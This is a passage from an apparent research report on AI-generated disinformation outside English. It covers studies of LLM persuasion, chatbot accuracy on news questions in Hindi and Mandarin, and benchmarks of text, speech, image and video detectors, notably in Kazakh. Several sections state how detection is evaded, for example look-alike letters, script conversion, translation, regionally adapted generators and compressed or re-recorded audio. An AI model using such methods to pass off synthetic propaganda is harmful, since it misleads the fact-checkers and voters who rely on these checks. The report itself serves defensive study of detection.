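A reader who cannot tell that a machine wrote a message may still not be persuaded by it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared persuasion by language models with persuasion by people. The studies had 17,422 participants, most of them from English-speaking countries. The pooled difference was practically zero (Hedges' *g* = 0.02, *p* = 0.53). Hedges' *g* expresses the gap between two groups in standard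 deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

On average, models persuade readers about as well as human propagandists do, at a fraction of the cost, which supports the cost argument. Results varied widely between studies. The choice of model, the form of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82% of that variation, although this figure is uncertain because it is based on only 12 effect sizes.

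Whether the finding holds in low-resource languages is unknown. A model that writes stilted Amharic would presumably persuade fewer people than a good Amharic writer, but no trial seems to have measured the difference in Amharic, Bengali, Hindi, Swahili or Hausa. Even experiments that compare languages tend to use ones close to English. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) had people write advertisements for the World Wildlife Fund with AI help in English and in Spanish, which it classed as the "lower-resource" language.

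Wang and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence about persuasion. They also asked their annotators which text they preferred, and the answers split about evenly between human and machine. When annotators could not clearly tell the source, they tended to favour the machine's text. Liking a text does not mean being persuaded by it, but the machine text evidently did not put native speakers off.

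### Falsehoods nobody intended

Chatbots can also spread falsehoods without any attacker, by giving wrong answers to people who ask about the news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026, using 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on each day's BBC stories in six languages. Accuracy was between 88.9% and 91.3% in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79.3% in Hindi, and all six chatbots did worst in Hindi.

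The chatbots wrote fluent Hindi, a language with hundreds of millions of speakers, but had trouble finding the right sources. Across all languages, over 70% of errors arose because a chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source from the one it needed. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. In one case, the BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots that found English sources answered 10 to 12%.

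The sailors example also shows that an "error" here need not be a falsehood. The English figure may be defensible, and the answer was marked wrong only because it differed from the Hindi article. Part of the gap also arose because the BBC's Hindi stories included more local news, transport and education, subjects on which chatbots did worse in every language. Suzgun and colleagues found that comparing like with like narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The test was also easier than real life, because the BBC is unusually easy to find online and the questions were multiple choice. On a separate day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words. Chatbots would very likely do worse in a language with only a few small news outlets than they did in Hindi.

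The researchers also tried questions with a false detail built in. Chatbots that had scored 88 to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19 and 70% on these, and the most susceptible one accepted the invented detail 64% of the time. This is probably the most worrying result for anyone who hopes chatbots will replace missing fact-checkers, because someone who has heard a false rumour that polling stations have moved is likely to ask where they are now rather than whether they have moved.

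*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), an older study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, covers more languages but compares them less well. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters judged 2,709 answers from four chatbots in 14 languages. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources, and a significant accuracy problem in 20%. Across 23 groups of answers, each from one broadcaster in one language, the share with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%. Each group had only about 120 answers and its own judges, and the EBU warns against reading the range as a comparison of languages. Georgia's broadcaster reported that chatbots asked to use its website mostly fell back on English summaries, a pattern Suzgun and colleagues later found in Hindi.

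Chatbots can also give poor answers in languages with plentiful text, depending on who wrote it. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims that favour the Chinese government. Asked the sort of questions that ordinary users might ask, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English, although three of them, including ChatGPT, did worse in English. Mandarin is among the world's best-resourced languages, but state media dominate what a chatbot finds in it.

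The subject made as much difference as the language. In English, the chatbots repeated 15% of the false claims about the West and 33% of those about Taiwan. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media report little of Taiwan's local news, so Chinese state media fill the gap. If so, a chatbot could repeat a false rumour about a district election in Bangladesh even when the user asks in English.

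The results of such audits vary considerably with the questions and the scoring. NewsGuard's *AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots Multilingual Edition* (2025), an earlier test in seven languages, found that chatbots failed more than half the time in Russian and Chinese, but it counted refusals to answer as failures. The lowest failure rate was 34%, in French rather than English, according to NewsGuard's *AI’s Multilingual Failure* (2025). In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions about false stories from China, Iran and Russia. As far as their published descriptions show, none of these audits covered a low-resource language.

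Some companies have their chatbots decline questions about elections to avoid giving wrong answers. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) measured how often Microsoft's Copilot did this. For the European Parliament election, it declined 93% of questions in English, 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. For the American election, it declined 96% in English and 20% in German, so low rates were not limited to small languages. These figures don't measure how often Copilot's answers were correct. Greek speakers may have received correct answers to questions that Copilot declined in English, but whether they were better served overall depends on how accurate the answers were.

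## Benchmarks of text detectors outside English

An authorship detector is a program that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. It can sometimes distinguish machine-written text from human writing when readers cannot. Outside English, detectors' results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and much of the variation depends on whether anyone has adapted the detector to the language.

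### Scoring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token and usually choosing one of the likelier candidates. Machine-written text therefore tends to consist of tokens that other models would also have predicted, while people more often write something unexpected. To measure this, a detector runs a model over the finished text and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token before reaching it. The average surprise over the text's *L* tokens is its log-perplexity:

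log PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(token | earlier tokens)

Low perplexity means that a text is predictable, but a machine can also write surprising text if a user asks for it. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. GPT-4's answer combined such unlikely words that it scored 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. A detector that relied on perplexity alone would classify it as human-written.

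Their program, Binoculars, allows for this by using two models. At each position in the text, both models give a probability to every token *v* in a shared vocabulary. The program then calculates how surprising one model's predictions are to the other, which is the cross-perplexity:

log X-PPL = −(1/*L*) Σ Σ *p*₁(*v*) log *p*₂(*v*)

The inner sum covers the vocabulary, and the outer sum covers the positions in the text. An unusual subject raises both the perplexity and the cross-perplexity, so dividing log PPL by log X-PPL cancels much of its effect. The capybara text scored 0.73, below the fixed threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-written. On English news, stories and student essays, Binoculars detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts and wrongly flagged 0.01% of human ones.

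DetectGPT, the predecessor of Fast-DetectGPT, makes many small changes to a text and checks whether a model then assigns it a lower probability. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026) explain in *Luminol-AIDetect* that changes usually make machine text less probable because its words were already close to the most probable ones. Changes to human text don't lower its probability as consistently. Fast-DetectGPT saves time by comparing the text's tokens with alternatives drawn from a model's own predictions.

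Neither program needs labelled examples, which makes both attractive for low-resource languages, but both need a model that predicts the language well. Models split text into tokens from a fixed list, which developers compile mostly from text in well-resourced languages. A common English word is often a single token, while a word in a poorly covered language may break into many fragments or even single letters. The average surprise can then depend more on how the model predicts spelling than on which words the writer chose. La Cava and Tagarelli also point out that the signal these programs detect varies with the scoring model.

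In a test on Kazakh, detector performance depended heavily on the underlying model. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Mansur Ozaman ran Binoculars with several pairs of models and measured the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a more machine-like score than a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Binoculars scored 0.931 with Google's Gemma-4-E2B and 0.664 with Llama-3.2-3B, but only 0.509 with Qwen3-4B, barely better than guessing. Extra training on Kazakh raised Fast-DetectGPT's score with another model, mGPT, from 0.808 to 0.849.

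### Training a classifier on examples

The other common method is to train a classifier. Developers start with a multilingual model such as mDeBERTa or XLM-RoBERTa, which was trained on text in about a hundred languages. They train it further on thousands of texts labeled "human" or "machine" until it gives the machine texts higher scores. It then flags any text that scores above a threshold, usually 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

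Classifiers learn their own features from the training data, so they may rely on incidental differences between the human and generated texts. In Ozaman's Kazakh test set, 86% of the human passages contained a digit, compared with 28% of the passages from the generators used in training. A simple formula based on 23 surface features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.998 for the best classifiers. The classifiers were probably detecting, in part, the difference between a passage cut from a web page and a complete short composition.

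Classifiers trained on the language usually outperform detectors that score a text's predictability. In *CEAID*, Macko and Kopal (2025) compared ten detectors in Croatian, Czech, German, Hungarian, Polish, Slovak and Slovenian. The best classifiers they trained on these languages scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Two predictability-based detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, scored 0.79 and 0.77, and three ready-made classifiers scored between 0.56 and 0.67.

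Training on neighbouring languages was often enough. Macko and Kopal had too little social media text in Slovak and Slovenian to train on either, but classifiers trained on the other five languages averaged 0.969 in Slovak and 0.941 in Slovenian. Closely related languages did not always transfer well. Training on Croatian alone gave only 0.859 in Slovenian, a close relative, while training on German alone gave 0.934. The machine texts came from models as old as GPT-3.5, and all seven languages use the Latin alphabet, so transfer was probably easier than it would be between languages such as Hindi and Khumi.

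In *IndicDetect* (Devalla, Wu and colleagues, 2026), classifiers also did better than predictability scores in Hindi, Telugu and Tamil. The predictability scores did considerably worse when the text came from an unfamiliar generator or when the researchers altered it, for example by misspelling words or translating it into Chinese and back. Alterations reduced performance most in Hindi, which has more digital text than the other two languages, so the amount of data in a language does not fully explain the results. The researchers kept only single-language passages of at least 400 tokens, so the benchmark provides little evidence about detection in Indian WhatsApp messages, which are often short and mixed with English.

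A good score on a small dataset may also be partly an artefact of how the data were split. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, collected 1,800 human texts in Urdu and had three chatbots rephrase them to make 1,800 machine texts. Their best classifier, based on mDeBERTa, reached an F1 score of 91.3. But the researchers cut the longer texts into overlapping pieces before dividing the pieces between training and testing. Pieces of the same article, sometimes sharing sentences, could therefore end up in both sets, which probably raised the score.

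### Two tasks in 78 languages

Lucas and colleagues tested far more languages in BLUFF, the source of the figures on usable machine output. Of the dataset's 201,279 items, 122,836 are based on human-written fact-checks and news, and the rest are machine-generated. They class 20 of the 78 languages as high-resource and the other 58 as low-resource.

BLUFF tests false claim detection and authorship detection separately. In both tasks, the researchers first trained each model without the languages they would test it on, and then trained it on all the languages together. The table gives the gap between each model's macro-F1 scores in high-resource and low-resource languages. A negative number means the model did better in the low-resource ones.

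| Model | False claims: test languages not in training | False claims: all languages in training | Authorship: test languages not in training | Authorship: all languages in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.9 | −4.5 |
| mDeBERTa | 8.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 | −5.4 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 9.0 | 0.1 | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| mBERT | 10.7 | 1.4 | 7.1 | −5.7 |
| XLM-100 | 8.6 | 4.8 | 12.4 | −2.3 |

Models usually scored lower in low-resource languages when training left those languages out, but the gap was often small. LaBSE, the best model for false claims, scored 96.8 in high-resource languages and 94.9 in low-resource ones. Joint training removed most of the gap for several models, but XLM-V's gap on false claims rose from 18.5 points to 19.5.

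The study's most quoted figure, a gap of 25.3 points, comes from a harder version of the false claims task, in which models sorted texts into eight classes based on both whether they were false and how they had been made. The gap is that of XLM-100, a fairly weak model, which scored 53.5 in high-resource languages and 28.2 in low-resource ones. The strongest model on this task, XLM-RoBERTa-large, fell by 10.7 points, from 66.4 to 55.7. After joint training, both models did slightly better in the low-resource languages.

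Some comparisons in the study mix models. In a four-way authorship test, programs had to distinguish human writing, machine writing, machine translation and text that a person and a machine had both worked on. The study reports a gap of 18.5 points, but this compares mBERT's score in high-resource languages with XLM-RoBERTa-large's score in low-resource ones. mBERT's score was 23.4 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and XLM-RoBERTa-large's was 15.0 points lower.

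Surprisingly, authorship detectors did better in languages with less data. This may be because 20 of the 58 low-resource languages had no original human-written items, so software translated items into them from other languages. A classifier could then score well by recognising translated text, or by linking certain languages with certain labels. Lucas and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it is a good reason not to read the negative gaps as a real advantage.

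The very high scores for false claims need even more caution. Unlike programs that check claims against evidence, these classifiers can learn only how false items in the training data tend to be worded, and the machine-made falsehoods in BLUFF all came from one standard set of instructions. The classifiers may therefore miss a lie written in a neutral style, such as a wrong address for a polling station.

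Lucas and colleagues also tested their trained false claim detectors on 36,612 items from 28 other sources in 53 languages. mDeBERTa scored highest, at only 67.3. LaBSE scored 47.5, down from an average of 97.2 on BLUFF's own test items. Its score dropped about 50 points on unfamiliar data, but less than two points between high-resource and low-resource languages within BLUFF. Detectors would have this kind of problem with unfamiliar data in English too. For a fact-checker whose incoming messages look nothing like the training data, 67.3 is probably a better guide to how well a detector will perform than 97.2.

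Transfer between languages depended partly on script. On false claims, models trained on languages in the Latin alphabet averaged 77 on languages in Cyrillic, 63 on those in Indic scripts and 47 on those in Arabic script. But even models trained on Arabic script scored only 40 on Arabic-script text, so the effects of script and of scarce data are hard to separate here.

General-purpose language models with no training for the tasks did badly. On authorship, the seven that Lucas and colleagues tested scored between 46 and 65, and guessing would score about 50. None had more than 8 billion parameters, so these results are very weak evidence of how the much larger models of late 2026 would do.

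### What happened in Kazakh

Ready-made authorship detectors can go wrong in languages they were not built for, such as Kazakh. The commercial detectors Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram do not list Kazakh as a supported language, so a university or newsroom must either trust a local vendor or download a free program. Ozaman tested five free programs, all trained on English, along with detectors adapted to Kazakh. The human passages dated from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The machine passages in this table came from four generators that also supplied the training text for the Kazakh detectors.

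| Authorship detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Machine passages caught |
|---|---|---|
| TMR (English-trained) | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib (English-trained) | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot (English-trained) | 25.5% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (English-trained) | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 (English-trained) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Binoculars with Gemma-4-E2B, Kazakh threshold | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| mDeBERTa trained on Kazakh, usual threshold | 7.6% | 100.0% |
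| mDeBERTa trained on Kazakh, Kazakh threshold | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| Released detector, AINA-KK-Det | 0.9% | 85.2% |

TMR flagged human passages more often than machine-generated ones, and HC3 flagged nothing. Changing the thresholds did not make the English-trained programs effective. When Ozaman set each program to flag about 1% of human Kazakh passages, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine-generated ones.

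The Kazakh mDeBERTa classifier had the opposite problem. It almost always scored machine text higher than human text, but the usual threshold of 0.5 was too low. Ozaman raised it using 391 human passages that the classifier had not trained on, and false alarms fell from 76 to 8 per 1,000. Anyone with a few hundred genuine local texts could do the same. However, at the higher threshold the classifier caught only 47.1% of passages from KazLLM and 62.7% from Sherkala, down from about 85% of each. Developers in the region had adapted both models to Kazakh.

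At the usual threshold, the classifier also flagged 24.4% of human passages as machine-written after Ozaman cut them to 50 words. This is partly because machine passages in the training data tended to be shorter than human ones, so the classifier had learned to associate short length with machine writing.

The classifier caught none of the machine-generated Kazakh passages after software converted them from Cyrillic to the 2021 version of the Latin alphabet. People write Kazakh mainly in Cyrillic, but Kazakhstan is officially moving to a Latin alphabet. Replacing 10% of suitable Cyrillic letters with identical-looking Latin ones cut the share caught from 99.0% to 63.3%. In Macko and Kopal's tests on Central European languages, look-alike letters reduced an XLM-RoBERTa classifier's AUROC from 0.954 to 0.522.

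Converting look-alike letters back to ordinary Cyrillic before scoring takes little effort and restored detection to 99.0% in both Kazakh tests. Flagging every text that contains such letters would be unfair, because 5.2% of the human passages contained them too.

The released detector combines several such repairs. It standardises the alphabet, uses different thresholds for short texts, and flags a text if either a classifier or Binoculars gives it a high enough score. It caught 92.9% of passages from two Gemma models it had not trained on, but only 61.3% from KazLLM and Sherkala together. An attacker who chose a model built for Kazakh speakers would therefore be more likely to avoid detection. The combination may have improved detection of these models, but the test was too small to establish that.

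Translation may give attackers an even easier way to evade detection. The Kazakh mDeBERTa classifier, with its stricter threshold, flagged only 7.9% of passages machine-translated from Russian. Whether a detector should flag a translation is debatable, since a person wrote the original, but someone who used software to translate existing Russian propaganda into Kazakh would mostly avoid detection.

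These figures are less certain than they look because Ozaman, a native speaker, judged only 33 of 52 human passages to be valid in a final check. Twelve of the others were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation. Ozaman could also see each passage's label. Bad samples do not explain why the English-trained programs failed, however, since TMR also flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages.

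Ozaman also chose the final version of the released detector after seeing test results, which tends to make a detector look better than it is. On separate data, the detector flagged 1.5% of human passages instead of 0.9%, and caught 89.0% of passages from the known generators. The test used cheaper or openly available relatives of the leading chatbots, not the flagship models that people use most, and included no commercial detector.

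### How many flags hit honest writers

As in the earlier tipline example, the share of wrong flags depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the share of texts that machines wrote, *f* the false positive rate and *r* the recall, the share of flags that fall on human writers is:

(1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *br*]

The table applies this to 10,000 Kazakh texts. It uses recall of about 55% for TMR and 84% for the released detector, measured over all the machine passages in the test, including those from unfamiliar generators.

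| Detector | Machine-written share | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that fall on human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 5% | 276 | 7,733 | 97% |
| TMR | 1% | 55 | 8,059 | 99% |
| Released detector | 5% | 421 | 86 | 17% |
| Released detector | 1% | 84 | 89 | 51% |

If machines wrote 5% of the texts, the released detector would be useful, but TMR would flag almost every text. If they wrote 1%, about half of even the released detector's flags would be wrong. Its actual false positive rate might also be higher than 0.9%, since the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.4% to 2.7%. At 2.7%, about three quarters of the flags would fall on human writers if machines wrote 1% of the texts.

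Short messages make this worse. The released detector caught only 41.1% of machine-written passages after Ozaman cut them to 50 words, and it wrongly flagged 1.0% of human-written passages of that length. If 1% of the passages it checked were machine-written, roughly 70% of its flags would be wrong. Many forwarded messages are shorter than 50 words.

Ozaman recommends treating a detector's flag as a reason for a conversation and never as proof. That advice suits a teacher with a student's essay, but tipline staff who receive an anonymous forward have nobody to talk to. Even if the flag is correct, they would still have to check the claim.

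### Complex grammar and scarce data

*DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark, seems to show that language has little effect on detector performance. It contains 3.46 million texts in eight languages and groups the languages by complexity, meaning how elaborate their word forms are and how much they differ from English. Four authorship detectors had an average F1 score of 81.9 in the high-complexity group (Arabic, Chinese and Russian), 83.5 in the middle group (French, German, Portuguese and Spanish) and 80.5 in English. Arabic had the highest score, at 85.6.

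These results are compatible with the failures in Kazakh, because a language can have complex grammar without being short of data. Arabic has elaborate word forms, but models learn to predict it well because there is an enormous amount of digital text in it. Many creole languages have fairly simple word forms but very little digital text. In Lucas and colleagues' test of false claim detection, models trained and tested on creoles scored only 23, the worst result among models trained and tested on the same language family. Wu and colleagues chose eight languages that companies commonly use, gave each the same amount of training data, and listed the absence of regional languages among their study's limits. Their study provides good evidence that elaborate grammar is no great obstacle to detection, but it cannot show how detectors cope with a shortage of data.

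On the shortest texts, detectors scored between 45 and 55 in Arabic, Chinese and Russian, and between 55 and 65 in the other five of these eight languages. The gap narrowed as texts got longer, so an average over long passages may hide a disadvantage that matters for chat messages.

Changes to the text generally lowered scores more than changes of language. Wu and colleagues' mDeBERTa classifier scored 99.96 in ordinary conditions and 97.63 on languages missing from its training data. Paraphrasing reduced its score to 73.43. When it also had to recognise a third category, human writing that a model had polished, expanded or shortened, its score on unfamiliar languages fell to 76.26. That category could soon be very large in countries where many people use AI to tidy up their writing.

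Authorship detectors therefore do worse in low-resource languages when people use them off the shelf, but training and calibrating a detector for the language can shrink the gap a lot. Ozaman's experiments took only about 25 hours of GPU time in total, and training one classifier took about ten minutes. The defender's fixed cost per language for this kind of detector is probably far below the $400,000 invented for the cost model, although someone would have to keep updating the detector as new generators appear.

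Building and testing a detector requires human texts that predate ChatGPT, models that write the language well enough to supply examples, and native speakers to check both, all of which can be hard to obtain. Kazakh had an archived Wikipedia and pages from 27 news outlets. Khumi has nothing comparable, so nobody could yet build or properly test a detector for it.

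## Tests of audio, image and video detectors

A text detector's accuracy is limited by how well its underlying model handles the language. Audio, image and video detectors can in principle do without such a model, because they look for traces that generating software leaves in a file, whatever is being said. They should therefore work better than text detectors in languages with little data. In a very large test, the newest detector of synthetic speech detected almost every fake Hindi and Bengali clip. However, test recordings are mostly clean, unlike most of the voice notes that fact-checkers receive.

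### What the programs look for

Voice-cloning software usually works in two steps. One model predicts a compact description of the sound, and another turns that description into a waveform. The second step tends to leave small irregularities that people can't hear, for instance in the highest frequencies. A synthetic speech detector is a classifier trained on thousands of genuine and synthetic clips to recognise these irregularities.

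An audio detector can separate genuine clips from fake ones without understanding the words. But it may rely on incidental differences between the two groups, as the Kazakh text classifiers did. If all the genuine clips it was trained on come from English speakers in quiet rooms, it may treat unfamiliar consonants or a cheap microphone as signs of synthesis. Accents alone may cause errors. Kumar, Verma and More (2025) argue in *IndieFake Dataset* that existing collections contain too few of them, and assembled 27 hours of genuine and fake English from 50 Indian speakers. Detectors performed worse on this collection than on In-The-Wild, an established benchmark.

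Image detectors look for the faint noise that a camera's sensor adds, which image generators don't reproduce exactly, and for regular patterns that the generators add. These traces don't depend on language, but a detector's accuracy does depend on the pictures used to train it. In *TRIED* (2025), anlen and Wojciak of the human rights organisation WITNESS note that popular training sets consist largely of white faces, which makes detectors more likely to label non-white faces as fake. Dark skin and heavy compression together hindered the analysis of one Ghanaian politician's video. Phone models missing from the training data could presumably cause similar errors, since many phones sharpen and retouch photos automatically.

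Some video detectors also check whether the lips match the sound. The University at Buffalo's *Result Details* (2025) describes one that builds on audio-visual speech recognition, which is software that recognizes speech from both lip movements and sound. This method probably depends on language to some degree, because the software learns which mouth shapes go with which sounds from speech in particular languages. It also needs a visible mouth, and the Buffalo detector works best with a single face looking straight at the camera.

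Early deepfakes mostly showed faces, so detector developers concentrated on them, as Shaastra's *Believe it or not* explains. Newer generators can invent a whole scene. Wojciak and anlen (2025) found in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* that many detectors were ineffective on footage of explosions, fires and night-time operations because their developers had built them to analyse faces. A fake video of a burning polling station would pose the same problem in any language.

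### Error rates in languages new to the detector

Raising a detector's threshold for calling a clip fake makes it flag fewer genuine clips but miss more fakes. Speech researchers usually report the *equal error rate*, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine clips flagged as fake equals the share of fakes missed. A perfect detector has a rate of 0%, and guessing gives 50%.

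The measure is slightly flattering, because researchers find that threshold with the answers in front of them. A tipline has to choose one in advance, and the Kazakh experiments showed how badly a borrowed threshold can fit a new language. Even at the ideal threshold, the share of correct flags depends on the base rate:

| Equal error rate | Correct flags if 1% of clips are synthetic | If 5% are | If 50% are |
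|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 8% | 10% | 38% | 92% |
| 30% | 2% | 11% | 70% |

*SpeechFake* (2025) offers the cleanest comparison of seen and unseen languages. It trained two detectors on English and Chinese only, then tested them in 46 languages. The training had included every speech generator in the test, so a new generator couldn't explain any drop in performance. After 20 rounds of training, error rates were minimal in English and Chinese but noticeably higher in the unseen languages, particularly French and Hindi. After 50 rounds, the gap was still significant for one detector, AASIST.

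The detectors performed poorly on French because they hadn't been trained on it, even though recorded French speech is abundant. A developer can fix this for Hindi or French by adding recordings to the training data, but for Khumi, someone would first have to record far more speech than Rashid's team did.

Detectors trained on English speech can perform very poorly on other languages. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues released IndicSynth, a collection of synthetic speech in 12 Indian languages. They used it to test AASIST and two other detectors that had been trained on ASVspoof 2019, a standard English collection. According to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the equal error rates ranged from 8% to 93%. A rate of 93% is far worse than guessing, and means that the detector nearly always scored genuine voices as more synthetic than fake ones. Language may not be the only cause, because the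 genuine speech came from a separate collection, IndicSUPERB, and the detectors may have been reacting partly to different microphones and rooms.

*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, from November 2026, also presents a much larger detector, which caught all but 17 of IndicSynth's 741,594 fakes in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu. Six of the 17 were in Bengali. The test contained no genuine speech, so a program that called every clip fake would have had a perfect score. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure false alarms on Indian-language audio, which is the figure a tipline would most need. The three speech generators in the test also date from 2023 or earlier, and propagandists in late 2026 have better ones.

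Some of those newer generators use a neural audio codec, which compresses sound into a string of codes that a model can predict much as it predicts words. *Bridging the SEA Gap* (2026) tested whether detectors recognise such speech in South-East Asian languages. General-purpose audio models were unreliable without extra training. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio had equal error rates of 8.2% and 5.4% on two sets of clips. These rates are fairly low, but if 5% of voice notes were synthetic, a detector with either rate would still flag more real notes than synthetic ones. SeaLLMs-Audio, a model adapted to the region's languages, did worse than Qwen2-Audio, so knowing the languages was evidently not the main requirement. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark for Indian languages.

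There seems to be no benchmark of fake speech devoted to African languages, although material for one exists in a few of them. DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, produced more than 2,500 hours of synthetic speech in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa to train programs that transcribe speech, at less than 1% of the cost of recording real speech. They released everything publicly, so anyone could train a Hausa detector on their synthetic clips and ordinary Hausa recordings. The low cost also helps people who want to fake a Hausa voice.

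### Compression, noise and copies of copies

Messaging apps compress voice notes by discarding detail that listeners would hardly miss, but detectors rely on that kind of detail. Background noise and music mask more of it. Playing a clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a second phone probably makes detection even harder, because the detector then receives a file recorded by a real microphone in a real room.

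All of these problems occur in practice. Wojciak and anlen describe an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, planned to disrupt an election. The analysts received a recording of the leak playing on another device. Detectors could not determine whether a walkie-talkie conversation from Sudan's civil war was genuine, which anlen and Wojciak attribute to radio speech occupying different frequencies from the training data. In another clip, supposedly of Georgia's president speaking, loud music hid the evidence. A detector can also give a single wrong label to a whole recording that mixes genuine and cloned voices.

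Poor quality helps fakes evade detection, but it can also lead detectors to flag genuine recordings as fake. Some online detectors flagged a genuine video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar. In Georgia, a detector flagged a video used as evidence against protesters, because someone had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle on it. The experts who reviewed the video recognised these as ordinary edits.

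Training on realistic material helps detectors. Both free and commercial detectors did poorly on *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), a benchmark of fakes that actually circulated, as anlen and Wojciak report. The free ones improved significantly after researchers fine-tuned them on similar material. Detectors' difficulty with low-quality files is therefore partly a training problem, like their difficulty with unfamiliar languages, but training cannot recover detail that compression has removed.

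In an interview in WITNESS's *IFRC World Disasters Report 2026* (2026), Sam Gregory, then the organisation's executive director, said detection tools were 85 to 90% accurate in the best circumstances, meaning high-quality files in English, Spanish or another major language that had not passed through a messaging app. This is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, and it is lower than laboratory scores above 99%. It is probably a better guide than those scores to accuracy on forwarded voice notes, though still optimistic.

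Gregory also said that AI-generated content had grown within a year from a small percentage of what fact-checkers handle to potentially a majority in conflicts in the Middle East. If that is right, a mediocre detector has become more useful there without improving, because more of the content it flags will actually be AI-generated.

### WITNESS's difficult cases

WITNESS has run a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force since March 2023. Fact-checkers, journalists and human rights workers send it suspicious files, and forensic experts analyse them with tools that the public mostly can't use. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the pilot involved about 40 experts and dozens of clips, six of which the Force chose to investigate in depth.

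According to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*, about 64% of the cases in the first two years were audio, 31% were video and 5% were images. About 30% came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result, for reasons such as heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. In 33%, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracing the accounts that had shared the file. WITNESS doesn't say how many cases these percentages represent or how long an answer took.

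The 36% combines failures from poor quality with failures from unfamiliar languages, so it doesn't show which caused more of them, but language was a problem in some cases. In 2025, according to Wojciak and anlen, the experts found that Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish were missing from the detectors' training data and that this limited the detectors' accuracy. Spanish is among the best-resourced languages, so a tool that lists a language as supported may still work poorly on some varieties of it.

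Wojciak and anlen think audio detectors are moving towards working equally well in all languages. The experts who use them would then be the weak point. Several did not know the language of a recording, so they had to rely entirely on a tool's result and could not notice when it was likely to be wrong. In another case, a native Spanish linguist recognised speech rhythms and grammar that helped confirm that a supposed recording of Morales was authentic. Detectors also can't recognise a human impersonator, because no machine made the voice. Experts can compare a recording with verified samples of the speaker if they have them. This works for a former president, but it failed for a local journalist in a case from Venezuela and would not help with an anonymous man who says he works for the election commission.

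These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often detectors fail in general. The Force analyses "some of the most difficult deepfake cases", according to WITNESS's *Expression of interest* form for new members, so its tools should fail more often than they would on ordinary clips. But a file reaches the Force only if a fact-checker or journalist with the right contacts has noticed it, which excludes most rumours in the smallest languages. A reliable-looking result also doesn't prove that the tools were right, because the truth about a leaked phone call may never come out. The cases do show that good tools can fail on important political recordings even when experts use them, and they show why.

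About a third of the Force's cases, Gregory said, involve people denying real events or dismissing real evidence as fake, which is known as the liar's dividend. In one case, a candidate for vice-president of Ghana claimed that a video of his own speech was a deepfake. The experts confirmed that the video was authentic but had difficulty demonstrating it. A detector can point to traces of synthesis, but if it finds none, compression may simply have removed them.

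In *TRIED*, anlen and Wojciak drew six criteria for a useful detection tool from this experience. The tool should work on the compressed, noisy files that people share, and explain its results. Users should be able to afford and operate it, if necessary without a stable internet connection. It should perform equally well across languages and groups of people, receive regular updates, and work alongside other ways of checking. The criteria are a sensible checklist for buyers, but they include no measured error rates.

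Explaining the result is perhaps the criterion developers neglect most often. Fact-checkers told WITNESS that they had trouble interpreting confidence scores. For example, the Buffalo program gave one clip a "fake probability" of 99.9%, which a user could easily mistake for proof.

To bring experts closer to the cases, WITNESS started its first regional force in September 2026, according to its *News and Events* page. The force is based in Brazil and is meant to pair Brazilian fact-checkers with forensic experts before the October election. Portuguese is a fairly easy language to begin with.

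### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

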